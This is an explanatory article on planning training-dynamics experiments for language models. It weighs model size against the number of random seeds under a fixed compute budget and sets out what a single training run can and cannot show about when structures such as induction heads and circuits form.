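# Model size or more random seeds: dividing a fixed budget in training-dynamics experiments

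## What a training run costs and what a seed changes

A training-dynamics experiment follows a neural network during training and records when particular abilities or internal mechanisms appear. Researchers often run these experiments on language models, which learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Training is the expensive part, so a team with a fixed budget can train either a few large models or many small ones that follow the same recipe and differ only by chance.

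### Steps, tokens and checkpoints

A language model consists of layers of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training starts from random weights and proceeds in steps. At each step, the training program feeds the model a batch of text, computes the loss (a measure of how badly the model predicted each next token) and adjusts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. A run is one training of one model, whether or not it finishes.

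The research group EleutherAI built the Pythia family of models for this kind of study. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the same English text in the same order. Each run lasted 143,000 steps, and each step used 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens. That is 2,097,152 tokens per step and 299,892,736,000, or about 300 billion, per run. Because the batch size is constant, a step number converts directly to a token count, so step 1,000 falls at about 2.1 billion tokens.

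A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights saved at a given step so that researchers can later examine the partly trained model. Biderman and colleagues saved 154 per run: one before training, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then one every 1,000 steps.

### Dating an induction head

Here, "structure" means a skill, a phase of learning or a piece of internal machinery whose appearance during training an experimenter wants to date. A standard example is the induction head, a type of attention head. Transformers, the usual design for language models, contain many attention heads, which are components that bring information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. An induction head continues a repeated sequence by finding its earlier occurrence. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it attends to the word that followed "cat" the first time and makes "sat" more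 likely.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define induction heads by a test. The experimenter feeds the model a sequence of random tokens and then repeats it, so the model can't rely on memorised phrases. A head passes if it attends back to the token that followed the current one the first time (prefix matching) and makes the model more likely to predict that token (copying). The mechanism needs a second head in an earlier layer, which copies information about each token into the position after it. Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads never form in one-layer models.

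To find when induction heads form, experimenters score every head for prefix matching at every checkpoint and choose a threshold. The onset is the first training step, or token count, at which a head's score reaches that threshold. The choice of threshold matters less when the score jumps than when it rises gradually. Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form abruptly, somewhere between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens.

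On the Pythia schedule, that window runs from about step 1,190 to step 2,380 and contains one checkpoint, at step 2,000. Two runs whose heads formed at steps 1,100 and 1,900 would both get an onset of 2,000. Olsson and colleagues had a similar problem with their large models, for which they had only 15 points in time, so they treat the coincidences they saw there as weaker evidence.

### What a seed fixes

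A seed is the number that starts a computer's random number generator, and the same seed always produces the same series of numbers. In language-model training, the seed mainly determines the initial weights and the order in which the model sees the text.

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, extended Pythia in this direction. They took five sizes, 14M, 31M, 70M, 160M and 410M (M for million parameters), and trained each with nine new seeds, which together with the existing run gives ten seeds per size and fifty runs in all. The text order needs a footnote. Their software shuffles whole documents first and then packs them into sequences of fixed length, so a new seed cuts the text at different places and produces sequences that occur in no other run. They therefore speak of "batch composition" and avoid "data order".

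A single seed thus sets both the initial weights and the data order, but an experimenter can vary them separately. EleutherAI's *PolyPythias* collection of released models includes six additional 160M runs for this purpose. Three differ from the original run only in the data, and three only in the initial weights. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) measured the two effects in a 300-million-parameter model trained on only 200 million tokens, with five runs per condition. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0082 when both varied, 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied and 0.0072 when only the data order varied. Five runs are too few to rank these figures, but if the two sources added up as independent errors do, varying both would give about 0.0105. Either source alone seems enough to produce nearly all the spread.

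### What a fixed seed leaves to chance

Two runs with the same seed can differ because the hardware adds its own randomness. Computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. In single precision, for example, (0.000001 + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000 gives zero, but 0.000001 + (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) gives 0.000001 (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *DASH*). A graphics processor (GPU) splits a long sum among many units and, by default, adds their partial results in whatever order the units finish, which the seed doesn't control. Programmers can force a fixed order, but in FlashAttention-3, a widely used implementation of attention, this slows the backward pass (the half of the computation that works out how to change the weights) by up to 37.9 percent.

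Training amplifies even tiny rounding differences. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained a small image classifier 100 times for each source of randomness while holding the others fixed. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.23 percentage points when only the initial weights varied and 0.22 when only hardware-level randomness did. Changing one weight by the smallest amount the number format allows had nearly the same effect, both in this network and in a small language model. Their networks are tiny and old by current standards, so the effects may not be as similar in large transformers. But Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, confirm that extremely small disturbances early in training reliably make otherwise identical runs diverge.

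It is less clear how long the sensitive period lasts. Kwok and colleagues report that the effect shrinks rapidly during training, whereas Summers and Dinneen still got almost the full spread when they introduced randomness only after 50 of 500 passes through the data. The results may differ because Kwok and colleagues mostly measured distances between networks, while Summers and Dinneen measured the spread of final accuracy. Someone who retrains "seed 3" to save more checkpoints around an onset should first check that the new run matches the old one.

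### The cost rule

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, give the usual estimate of what a run costs:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the number of arithmetic operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For each token, the forward pass uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. The backward pass takes about twice as many, 4N. The total is about 6N operations per token, or 6ND for the whole run.

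For the 70M Pythia model, this gives 6 × 70 million × 300 billion, or 1.26 × 10²⁰ operations. The table shows the operation counts for the other sizes too, along with the GPU time that Biderman and colleagues measured on Nvidia A100 processors. Their list of GPU times does not include the two smallest models.

| Model size | Operations, one run | Operations, ten seeds | Measured GPU-hours, one run |
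|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 2.5 × 10¹⁹ | 2.5 × 10²⁰ | not listed |
| 31M | 5.6 × 10¹⁹ | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | not listed |
| 70M | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 1.3 × 10²¹ | 510 |
| 160M | 2.9 × 10²⁰ | 2.9 × 10²¹ | 1,030 |
| 410M | 7.4 × 10²⁰ | 7.4 × 10²¹ | 2,540 |
| 6.9B | 1.24 × 10²² | – | 33,500 |

The five small sizes sum to 685 million parameters. Ten seeds of each bring the total to 6.85 billion, so training them all takes 6 × 6.85 billion × 300 billion = 1.23 × 10²² operations. One run of the 6.9-billion-parameter model (6.9B) takes 1.24 × 10²². By this rule, fifty small runs use the same amount of compute as one large run, to within a percent. The 410M model accounts for 60 percent of the compute for the fifty runs, and the 14M and 31M models together account for under 7 percent.

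The rule is rough for the smallest models because most of their parameters are in two large embedding matrices. Only 18.9 million parameters lie outside these matrices in the 70M model, compared with 6.44 billion in the 6.9B model. The input matrix, which turns vocabulary entries into numbers, works as a lookup table and takes almost no compute. The output matrix, which turns numbers back into vocabulary entries, requires a full matrix multiplication. Researchers have not settled on one way of counting these parameters. Kaplan and colleagues leave embeddings out of N, while the later "Chinchilla" scaling study counts every parameter, as *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) explains. *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026), where the two matrices hold between 15 and 67 percent of all parameters, counts the output matrix but not the input matrix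 when it estimates compute. Counted that way, the 70M model has about 45 million parameters, the 6.9B model's total barely changes, and the fifty small runs together use about 15 to 20 percent less compute than the large one.

The comparison reverses when measured in GPU-hours. Ten seeds at 70M, 160M and 410M would take 40,800 GPU-hours at the speeds Biderman and colleagues achieved, which is 22 percent more than the 33,500 hours of the 6.9B run, even without the twenty smallest runs. Small models keep a GPU less busy. Dividing 6ND by GPU time gives about 103 trillion operations per second per GPU for the 6.9B model and 69 trillion for the 70M model. Part of the gap arises because 6ND omits the work of comparing tokens with one another in attention. By the formula in Kaplan and colleagues, this work adds about a third to the computation in the layers of the 70M model, against 4 percent at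 6.9B. For a budget in GPU-hours, timing a few hundred steps at each size is safer than relying on 6ND alone.

Either plan needs about 2.1 terabytes of storage if each run saves 154 checkpoints at two bytes per parameter. But the fifty runs produce 7,700 checkpoints to analyse, compared with 154 for the single run. Van der Wal and colleagues evaluated only a subset of their checkpoints to limit the cost.

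### Fifty runs or one

EleutherAI researchers have prioritized model size in one study and seeds in another. Biderman and colleagues trained one copy of each model because they judged repetition "ruinously expensive", estimating that 25 seeds would cost about 10 million US dollars. If that figure covers all eight sizes, it implies about three dollars per GPU-hour and roughly 100,000 dollars for the 6.9B run. Two years later, van der Wal and colleagues trained models no larger than 410M parameters and used their compute for seeds and closely spaced checkpoints.

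With fifty runs, ten seeds at each size, an experimenter can measure how much the onset of a structure varies between seeds, whether some seeds never form it, and whether 70M and 410M models differ by more than two 70M models do. The experimenter can also identify outliers. Most of the PolyPythias runs resembled one another, but two of the ten at 410M did not, and a team with a single run could have gotten either of those without being able to tell it was unusual.

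The single large run can show whether something happens at 6.9 billion parameters. For some structures, small models may be a fair substitute. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) tracked several kinds of attention head in Pythia models from 70M to 2.8B and found that they emerge at similar token counts regardless of model size. Other effects do not show up in small models. Biderman and colleagues tested their models on multiplication problems and compared accuracy when the terms were common in the training text with accuracy when they were rare. With four worked examples in the prompt, the gap at the end of training was 66 points for the 2.8B model and 13 for the 1.0B model. They date the change to after step 65,000, in models of 2.8 billion parameters and up. Running more seeds at 410M would not have revealed it. However, the date is based on one run per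 size and on checkpoints 26,000 steps apart, and those runs cannot show how much it would shift with a second seed.

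## Stating the claim: what a single run can and cannot support

A researcher who reports that an induction head formed around step 2,000 in a 410M model could mean two things. The narrow claim is that this model contains the head and acquired it around that step. The wide claim is that the training recipe produces such heads around that step, whatever the seed. Closer study of the model strengthens the narrow claim, but the researcher has seen only one of the possible runs that the wide claim covers.

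### Heads, prompts and checkpoints are not runs

Neuroscientists often face this problem because they record many neurons in very few animals. Fries and Maris (2021), in *What to do if N is two?*, imagine a study that records 100 neurons in one animal and finds that they fire faster in one condition than in another, with p below 0.05. The result supports an inference about all the neurons the team could have recorded in that animal. If 60 of the neurons come from one animal and 40 from another, the inference covers only the neurons of those two animals. Statisticians call this a fixed-effect analysis. To learn about animals in general, the team has to compute one value per animal and test across animals, which is a random-effects analysis.

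Runs in a training study correspond to animals in a neuroscience study, and heads, prompts and checkpoints correspond to neurons. A team that scores every head on thousands of prompts at 154 checkpoints of one run still has a sample size of one for any claim about the training recipe.

Taking more measurements of a single run makes the result for that run more precise, but it doesn't show how much results vary between seeds. Ince, Paton and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian inference of population prevalence*, simulated participants whose true effects had a standard deviation of 2, while single trials within a participant had a standard deviation of 10. The standard error of one participant's average falls from 10/√20, or about 2.2, with 20 trials to 0.45 with 500. The standard deviation between participants is still 2, and one participant's data contain no information about it. The counterpart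 in training is the between-seed spread, the standard deviation of a measurement across runs that differ only in seed. It can't be calculated from a single run because its formula divides by the number of runs minus one, which is zero.

Even the direction of an effect found in one participant may not hold for others. In one of these simulations, the average effect in the population was exactly zero, but 32 of the 50 participants showed a significant effect after 500 trials each, positive in some and negative in others. Someone who had tested only one of those 32 would have had good evidence about that participant but could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about the rest.

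### "It can form" and "it usually forms"

One run is enough to show that a structure can form. Fries and Maris give the example of a talking dog, where nobody would ask for a second one before accepting the report. Similarly, one model with an induction head refutes the claim that its recipe never produces one, provided that the test for induction heads is sound. A model without an induction head refutes the claim that the recipe always produces one.

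"It usually forms" is a claim about a proportion. Suppose that the structure fails to form in a fraction q of seeds. The chance that it forms in all of n independent seeds is then (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 percent and solving for q gives the 95 percent one-sided upper limit on the exception rate:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Fries and Maris use a version of this formula that allows for false positives in the test on each animal. The table gives both limits. The last column shows how often n seeds would all agree if the true exception rate were 20 percent, the share of outliers van der Wal and colleagues found among their 410M runs.

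| Seeds, all agreeing | Upper limit on exception rate | Upper limit if the test has 5% false positives | Chance of full agreement if 20% are exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 100% | 80% |
| 2 | 78% | 82% | 64% |
| 3 | 63% | 66% | 51% |
| 5 | 45% | 47% | 33% |
| 10 | 26% | 27% | 11% |
| 25 | 11% | 12% | 0.4% |

A single success therefore rules out only exception rates above 95 percent. If one in five seeds is an exception, a sample of three will contain no exceptions about half the time. It takes at least five seeds, all successful, to support a claim that a result holds "in most seeds", which Fries and Maris propose as the weakest claim about a population worth making. Lowering the limit on the exception rate below 10 percent takes 29 seeds that all succeed, and lowering it below 5 percent takes 59. These are upper limits, so ten successes in ten seeds are also compatible with an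 exception rate of zero. The limits also assume that nobody discarded a failed run before counting.

Ince and colleagues prefer a Bayesian calculation that initially treats every proportion as equally likely. If the test has no false positives, this assumption is worth exactly one extra agreeing seed, so the limit for a single run becomes 78 percent instead of 95. The improvement comes from the assumption, not from data. Ince, Kay and Schyns (2022), in *Within-participant statistics for cognitive science*, write that researchers can apply the method directly to deep neural networks but not to data from a single participant.

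### "It forms at step t" and "A forms before B"

More frequent checkpoints date an onset more precisely within one run, but the onset in the next seed may be far from that date.

A structure can form in every seed but at widely different training steps. Ince and colleagues simulated 20 participants who all had a brief brain response, peaking anywhere from 100 to 400 milliseconds. Tests within each participant gave an estimated prevalence of 100 percent, with an interval from 85 to 100, but the average across participants did not differ significantly from zero at any time point. Averaging head scores across seeds can mislead in a similar way, because abrupt jumps at different steps average into a slow rise. It is safer to find the onset in each run and then compare the onsets.

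The order in which two structures, A and B, form is easier to establish than when either one forms. If one seed runs late and delays both equally, A still comes before B. A single run establishes the order for that run, as long as a checkpoint falls between the two onsets. With more runs, each seed either matches the predicted order or doesn't. If both orders were equally likely, five seeds would all match the prediction with probability 1/32, or about 3 percent. Fries and Maris accordingly give five as the minimum for a one-sided sign test and six for a two-sided one. Sometimes the order follows from the mechanism. For example, an induction head can't work until an earlier layer passes on information about the previous token. But order alone doesn't show that A causes B, because both may depend on something that formed before either.

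### "Larger models form it earlier" and "the intervention moves it"

Both of these claims compare groups of runs. Suppose a team trains one 70M model and one 410M model and finds the earlier onset in the larger one. If size made no difference, that would still happen half the time. A size ladder, a series of models of increasing size trained by the same recipe, gives better evidence even with one run per size. Four onsets would fall in exactly the predicted order by chance once in 24 times, and five once in 120. Finding that order supports a trend across the whole ladder, if the runs are independent and the checkpoints are close enough to avoid ties. It doesn't show that any two neighbouring sizes differ.

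Testing an intervention on training, such as a change of architecture, requires at least one altered run and one ordinary run. The difference between them includes any difference the seeds would have produced anyway. Using the same seed for both doesn't remove the problem, since Kwok and colleagues found that tiny disturbances early in training make otherwise identical runs diverge. Two pairs of runs are hardly better than one. Fries and Maris calculate that if one of two animals shows a 100 percent increase, the other must show an increase between 85 and 115 percent for a t-test to reach significance. Likewise, if the intervention delays the onset by 1,000 steps in one pair of runs, the delay in the other must be between about 850 and 1,150 steps.

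Interventions on a model that has already been trained avoid this difficulty. An experimenter can measure the loss with a head switched on and again with it switched off. The weights are the same both times, so the seed can't explain the difference. The result supports a causal claim about that model, but it doesn't establish whether the corresponding head in a model trained from another seed has the same effect.

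### Induction heads, with one run per model

The 2022 study of induction heads contains most of these kinds of claim. Olsson and colleagues trained or reused 34 models, from one-layer networks to a 13-billion-parameter transformer, with one run each. They measured in-context learning as how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (the unit of loss) while induction heads were forming. They proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning.

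Their best evidence comes from more than 50,000 ablations, in which they removed one head from a trained model and measured the effect. In small models without the usual feed-forward layers, almost all in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads. That is a causal result about those models. They had no ablations for the full-scale models and rate the evidence there as correlational.

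They also changed the architecture. An attention head sets its attention by comparing a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token. In the "smeared key" models, each token's key is mixed with the key of the token before it, which gives a single layer what it needs for induction. A one-layer model with this change acquired in-context learning, which ordinary one-layer models barely do. One run is good evidence that this is possible. In two-layer models, in-context learning appeared earlier with the change, but there was only one run of each kind, so a difference between seeds could account for some of the difference in timing.

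The agreement across models supports a broad claim about a family of architectures. Induction heads formed in all of the roughly two dozen ordinary models with more than one layer. If those models are independent draws from the family, the upper limit on the family's exception rate is about 12 percent. For any one architecture, with one run on a given dataset, the limit is still 95 percent.

The runs weren't fully independent, however. All models trained on the same dataset saw the same examples in the same order, so a stretch of text that favoured induction would have affected them all at the same point. Olsson and colleagues saw the same transition in another set of small models trained only on books, which makes it less likely that a particular stretch of text caused it. The learning-rate schedule is harder to rule out. In the small models, the learning rate rose over the first 1.5 billion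 tokens, and the transition came at 1 to 3 billion. Olsson and colleagues judged that no scheduled change explained the transition. More seeds couldn't test this, because they would all follow the same schedule. A test would have to vary the length of the warm-up, the period in which the learning rate rises.

Comparing when changes occur in small and large models is even harder because their snapshots are spaced differently. The small models have a snapshot every 50 steps, or about 50 million tokens. For the full-scale models, the interval doubles each time, so the next snapshot after 2.15 billion tokens is at about 4.3 billion.

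Olsson and colleagues also list oddities they could not explain. The six-layer model with feed-forward layers had a sudden spike in its loss, and removing one of its induction heads had the opposite effect on in-context learning from removing the others. In the six-layer attention-only model, an unusual head appeared in the second half of training, and removing it had an effect similar to reversing the transition. Training a second seed of each model would have taken little compute and could have shown whether these oddities came from the architecture or from the particular run.

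### Circuits across the Pythia ladder

*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) calls the induction transition a standard reference point for claims about what emerges during training. Curt Tigges and colleagues extended the approach to whole circuits in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They define a circuit as the smallest set of connections that recovers at least 80 percent of a model's performance on a task when the rest of the network receives activations from an altered prompt. One of their four tasks is indirect object identification, in which the model should prefer "Ann" as the next word after "When Ann and Tom sat down, Tom passed the salt to".

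They searched for circuits at every checkpoint in one run per model size, from 70M to 2.8B parameters, and measured task performance in models of up to 12B. Name-mover heads, which copy the correct name to the output, formed after 2 to 8 billion training tokens across the model sizes. Once the circuit had formed, models from 160M to 2.8B solved the task with the same overall algorithm.

Their results also show why the wording of a claim matters. In the 160M model, head 6 in layer 4 became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion, though the model continued to solve the task. The claim that this head moves names was therefore true of one run for part of its training, while the broader claim that some heads in the circuit move names was true of every model size that learned the task.

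Each size has its own initial weights, so a single lucky initialisation can't explain the agreement across sizes, as it could with repeated measurements of one model. If the five sizes from 160M to 2.8B counted as five seeds, the upper limit on the rate of exceptions would be 45 percent. But all Pythia models were trained on the same text in the same order. They also share a warm-up, which van der Wal and colleagues say lasts about 2,000 steps, or 4 billion tokens, so it ends in the middle of the window in which the heads form. The heads might form at similar times because of the architecture, the text or the schedule. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one family of models. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* addresses this question by comparing formation times in three architectures of about a billion parameters, trained on different text.

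Differences between sizes are weaker evidence than the agreement, since each depends on individual runs:

- The 160M circuit has no duplicate-token heads (heads that detect a repeated name), while the larger models do.
- Models from 410M to 2.8B learn indirect object identification fastest, but the 6.9B and 12B models learn it about as slowly as the 160M model.
- The 70M model never learns the task. One failure is compatible with a success rate of up to 95 percent in other seeds, though the success of every larger model makes size a plausible reason.

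Tigges and colleagues also report that larger models have larger circuits, with correlations of 0.6, 0.72, 0.72 and 0.9 for the four tasks. They first averaged circuit size over all checkpoints, so each model contributes one data point however many checkpoints it has. With six model sizes, a correlation has to exceed 0.81 to be significant at the usual two-sided 5 percent level, and only the 0.9 does.

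### What later work repeated with several seeds

Researchers have since repeated parts of these two studies with several seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues tested behaviour in their fifty runs and found that models began to give non-random answers, and to improve in accuracy, at around 2.1 billion tokens. They connect this with the formation of induction heads because the timing matches, but they did not measure when the heads formed in each seed, and they leave that link to future work.

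*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) comes closer to the induction mechanism by studying its first half, the heads that attend to the previous token, across several seeds of the Pythia models. These heads appeared at similar times in different seeds but often in different layers. This supports a claim about when one component of the circuit appears, and it counts against any claim that names a specific layer from one run.

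The same contrast may hold for heads that help a model distinguish two senses of an ambiguous word. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) first found similar onsets for these heads in one 14M and one 410M model, then applied the same procedure to nine 14M seeds at all 154 checkpoints. *Position* (2026) cites a finding by Rivière and Trott that the most important of these heads appear in different layers in different seeds.

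*Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) tests the finished circuit more exhaustively. It compares GPT-2 small, an older OpenAI model, with five models of the same architecture that differ from one another only in seed, again on indirect object identification. It covers all 16,384 subsets of each model's 14 most influential heads and concludes that behaviour does not determine the circuit. An algorithm that Tigges and colleagues find at several model sizes can therefore depend on different sets of heads in different seeds.

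These studies don't use several seeds to measure when name-mover, successor or copy-suppression heads form. For those heads, the window of 2 to 8 billion tokens is still based on one run per size. The studies also don't repeat the smeared-key experiment, so the size of that shift in timing is as uncertain as it was in 2022.

### The neuroscientists' defence of small samples

Fries and Maris argue that the second monkey their field commonly expects adds very little, because finding an effect in two animals only shows that it is present in at least 18 percent of the population. They recommend that researchers publish results from one animal, describe them as results about that animal, and use five or more animals when the question is about the population. Most studies could then use half as many animals.

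Ince and colleagues see more value in the second individual, because it protects against a different error, which is finding a false effect by trying many analyses. At a 5 percent threshold, a researcher analyzing pure noise will find a "significant" effect in one participant after about 20 attempts. Finding one in two participants takes about 400 attempts, and in three about 8,000. Two seeds give little information about how common a structure is, but they are a good check that the researcher didn't find it by searching through heads and thresholds until something passed.

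Researchers can count training runs the way neuroscientists count participants. Neuroscientists can't assume that an effect occupies the same spot in every brain, so they search a whole region within each participant, correct for the number of places searched, and count the participants who pass. Heads with the same function also turn up in different layers across seeds, so comparing "layer 4, head 6" between runs would be meaningless. A researcher can instead search all the heads in each run, correct for the number searched, and count the runs that pass.

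Seeds have advantages over animals as a sample. A random number generator makes the draws independent, which is difficult to guarantee for animals from one colony. Experimenters can also copy a model and repeat an ablation as often as they like, so the evidence about a single model can be much better than that about a single monkey. But seeds cover a narrower population. Ten seeds share an architecture, a body of text and a schedule, so their agreement doesn't show what would happen if any of these changed.

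Stopping at one individual is easiest to justify when people want to know about that particular individual. For example, a team that studies a widely used model may only care how that model works. Otherwise the justification depends on the cost of a second run, which is a much weaker reason to stop at 70M parameters than at 6.9B. There can also be an ethical reason not to use another animal, but it has no obvious equivalent for a small training run.

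## How much runs differ in the released multi-seed suites

An experimenter needs an estimate of the spread between seeds before deciding how many runs to train. Getting it from a released multi-seed suite takes the least compute, because another team has already trained the models by the same recipe from different seeds. Most published figures from these suites concern benchmark scores and predictions rather than when a circuit first appears, but some suites include enough checkpoints to estimate that time for every seed.

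### The suites

Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, trained 25 copies of BERT-Base, a Google model that fills in hidden words instead of predicting the next one. Each run took four and a half days on 16 of Google's TPU chips. For five of the runs, they released 28 intermediate checkpoints, one every 20,000 steps up to step 200,000 and one every 100,000 steps after that. Each step covers 256 sequences of up to 512 tokens, so the model has processed about 2.6 billion tokens by the first checkpoint, and researchers can't use the suite to tell when BERT learned anything it picked up before that point.

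The Mistral project, also from 2021 and unrelated to the later company, released ten runs of GPT-2 in two sizes, with 600 checkpoints each. For *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten models with the architecture of Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 210 billion tokens each. By the 6ND rule, those ten runs together took about seven times the compute of all fifty PolyPythias runs. The models were never released, so other researchers have only the published statistics.

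Two newer suites, DataDecide and Delphi, have larger models but fewer seeds. DataDecide, a 2025 suite, was built to compare training texts. Delphi, which the open research community Marin released in 2026, extends to 9.7 billion parameters. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) compare three seeds per size from each suite in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*. *Meta Models* (2026) counts 88 Delphi runs in all, with three seeds each at 10²¹ and 10²² operations but only one run at 10²³.

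| Suite | Model sizes | Seeds | Checkpoints per run | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiBERTs | BERT-Base only | 25 | 28 intermediate, for five runs | yes |
| Mistral GPT-2 | 124M, 355M | 10 runs in all | 600 | yes |
| Llama-2-7B runs | 7B | 10 | 21 | no |
| PolyPythias | 14M, 31M, 70M, 160M, 410M | 10 per size | 154 | yes |
| DataDecide | 7M to 1.28B | 3 per size | some intermediate | yes |
| Delphi | 447M to 9.7B | 3 per size | at least the final one | yes |

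PolyPythias is usually the best place to start for finding when a structure forms in a next-token model, and the Mistral runs can check whether the result holds under a different training recipe. The Llama-2-7B checkpoints are 10 billion tokens apart, so even the first comes after the window in which Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form. The fifty PolyPythias runs may not all suit every purpose. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues kept only six of the ten seeds at 14M parameters and nine of the ten at 31M.

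Fewer seeds give a less precise estimate of the spread between runs. If a measurement is roughly normally distributed, the 95 percent interval for its true standard deviation is 0.69 to 1.83 times the estimate with ten seeds, 0.60 to 2.9 times with five, and 0.52 to 6.3 times with three. A standard deviation of 300 steps measured on three Delphi runs could therefore reflect a true value of almost 1,900 steps.

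### Benchmark scores in ten 7B models

Madaan and colleagues varied only the initial weights, which probably reduced the spread between runs very little. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained small models to test this and found that varying the data order as well increased disagreement between seeds by about 4 percent on average.

The table shows some of the results for the 7B models. The spread is the standard deviation across the ten seeds, averaged over the 21 checkpoints. The last column gives the margin of error usually reported for a single model, which allows for the limited number of test questions.

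| Benchmark | Questions | Final mean score | Between-seed spread | 95% margin, one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 10,042 | 70.1 | 0.21 | 0.93 |
| MMLU, answers written out | 14,042 | 37.5 | 0.22 | 0.79 |
| MMLU, answers as letters | 14,042 | 25.9 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1,165 | 39.7 | 0.80 | 2.74 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 164 | 11.9 | 1.11 | 3.98 |
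| COPA (causes and effects) | 100 | 78.8 | 2.15 | 8.30 |

Two runs with different seeds could easily score 3 points apart on COPA. The standard deviation of the difference between two runs is √2 times the spread, or 3.0 points for COPA and 0.3 for HellaSwag. Shorter tests are noisier, but the answer format also matters. MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, has the same 14,042 questions in both formats, but the spread is more than twice as large when the model has to answer with a letter. In that format, the models were still guessing after 210 billion tokens.

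The margin for one model is larger than the between-seed spread in every row because it accounts for how much the score would change with a new set of questions. All ten seeds were tested on the same questions, so a hard question lowers every score and largely cancels out when the seeds are compared. A researcher who uses the single-model margin to compare two recipes on the same test will therefore miss differences that they would have found using the between-seed spread.

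The format of a test can also change when a skill seems to appear. When Madaan and colleagues trained a 13B model for longer, its accuracy with letter answers jumped at around 800 billion tokens, long after its scores with written-out answers had started rising. This was a single run, so it doesn't show how much the timing of the jump varies between seeds.

Madaan and colleagues recommend replacing accuracy with a continuous score, such as the probability the model gives to an answer. Their argument relies partly on the ratio of the mean score to its standard deviation across seeds, which on HumanEval rises from 6.8 with accuracy to 124 with the continuous score. But the ratio also reaches 348 on MMLU with letter answers, where the models had learned nothing measurable, so a high ratio can mean only that the score barely moves. They also computed the rank correlation between score and training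 time, which is better evidence because it measures how steadily scores improve during training. With the continuous score, this correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.90 on COPA but fell from 0.74 to 0.30 on GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems. A designer who plans to date a skill by when its score crosses a threshold should first plot both kinds of score across a few seeds.

### Agreement between the PolyPythias runs

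PolyPythias is limited to small models, but it offers far more detail about the course of training. Van der Wal and colleagues identified similar learning phases in nearly all fifty runs. In the initial phase, from about step 1,000 to step 10,000, the models' internal representations take on most of their linguistic information. In the second, "critical" phase, which lasts until about step 100,000, the models settle on their answers, although accuracy falls again in the four smaller sizes. Earlier research had described this decline as saturation and linked it to small models' internal representations being too narrow for their vocabulary.

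Similar average scores don't mean that models answer the same questions correctly. To compare individual answers, van der Wal and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Kappa between each seed and the original run peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. On a test with four options that models choose equally often, chance agreement is 25 percent, so a kappa of 0.5 means that two models give the same answer 62.5 percent of the time.

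Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the models agree at the early peak, near step 1,000, because they all choose the same wrong default answer. If so, the peak doesn't show that training is most reproducible then. Their explanation fits each model's agreement with its own final answers, which was only about 0.5 at step 1,000 and rose for most of the remaining run. The seeds were therefore agreeing on answers that many of them would later change.

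They also trained probes, small classifiers that predict properties such as a word's part of speech from the model's internal activations. Across seven such tasks, they tracked probe accuracy, how compactly the model encoded the information, and how much the relevant directions in the representation rotated between checkpoints. The curves for different model sizes correlated at 0.99 for accuracy, 0.98 for compactness and 0.94 for rotation.

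These correlations compare model sizes, so they are weak evidence about the spread between seeds and even weaker evidence about onsets. Two curves that both start low, rise and level off will correlate strongly even if one rises a thousand steps later. The rotation curve also peaks when the shared warm-up ends, so part of the agreement may come from the learning-rate schedule.

### When the predictions diverge

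Kappa depends only on which answer a model ranks highest. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the full probabilities that PolyPythias models give to every possible next token. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for two models p and q is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(s) log [p(s) / q(s)]

summed over all tokens s. It is zero when the models give identical probabilities. If p gives one word a probability of 0.8 and q gives it 0.5, with a single alternative taking the rest, the divergence is 0.19 nats.

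Averaging over 4,662 tokens of text and all pairs of five seeds, Fehlauer and colleagues found four phases:

- Until about step 16, all models give nearly equal probability to every token, so they differ little.
- From step 16 to 256, they become more alike as they learn how often each word occurs, regardless of context.
- From step 256 to 2,000, they diverge sharply as they begin to use context.
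- After step 2,000, they slowly become more alike again.

The third phase is surprising because every model's loss keeps falling, yet the models get better at predicting text in different ways. The change to the fourth phase coincides with improving in-context learning, and Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that induction heads might stabilise training. However, the warm-up ends at the same point, and they acknowledge that it may distort the early phases. They also examined only checkpoints at roughly doubling step numbers, so the true boundary could lie anywhere between about steps 1,000 and 4,000.

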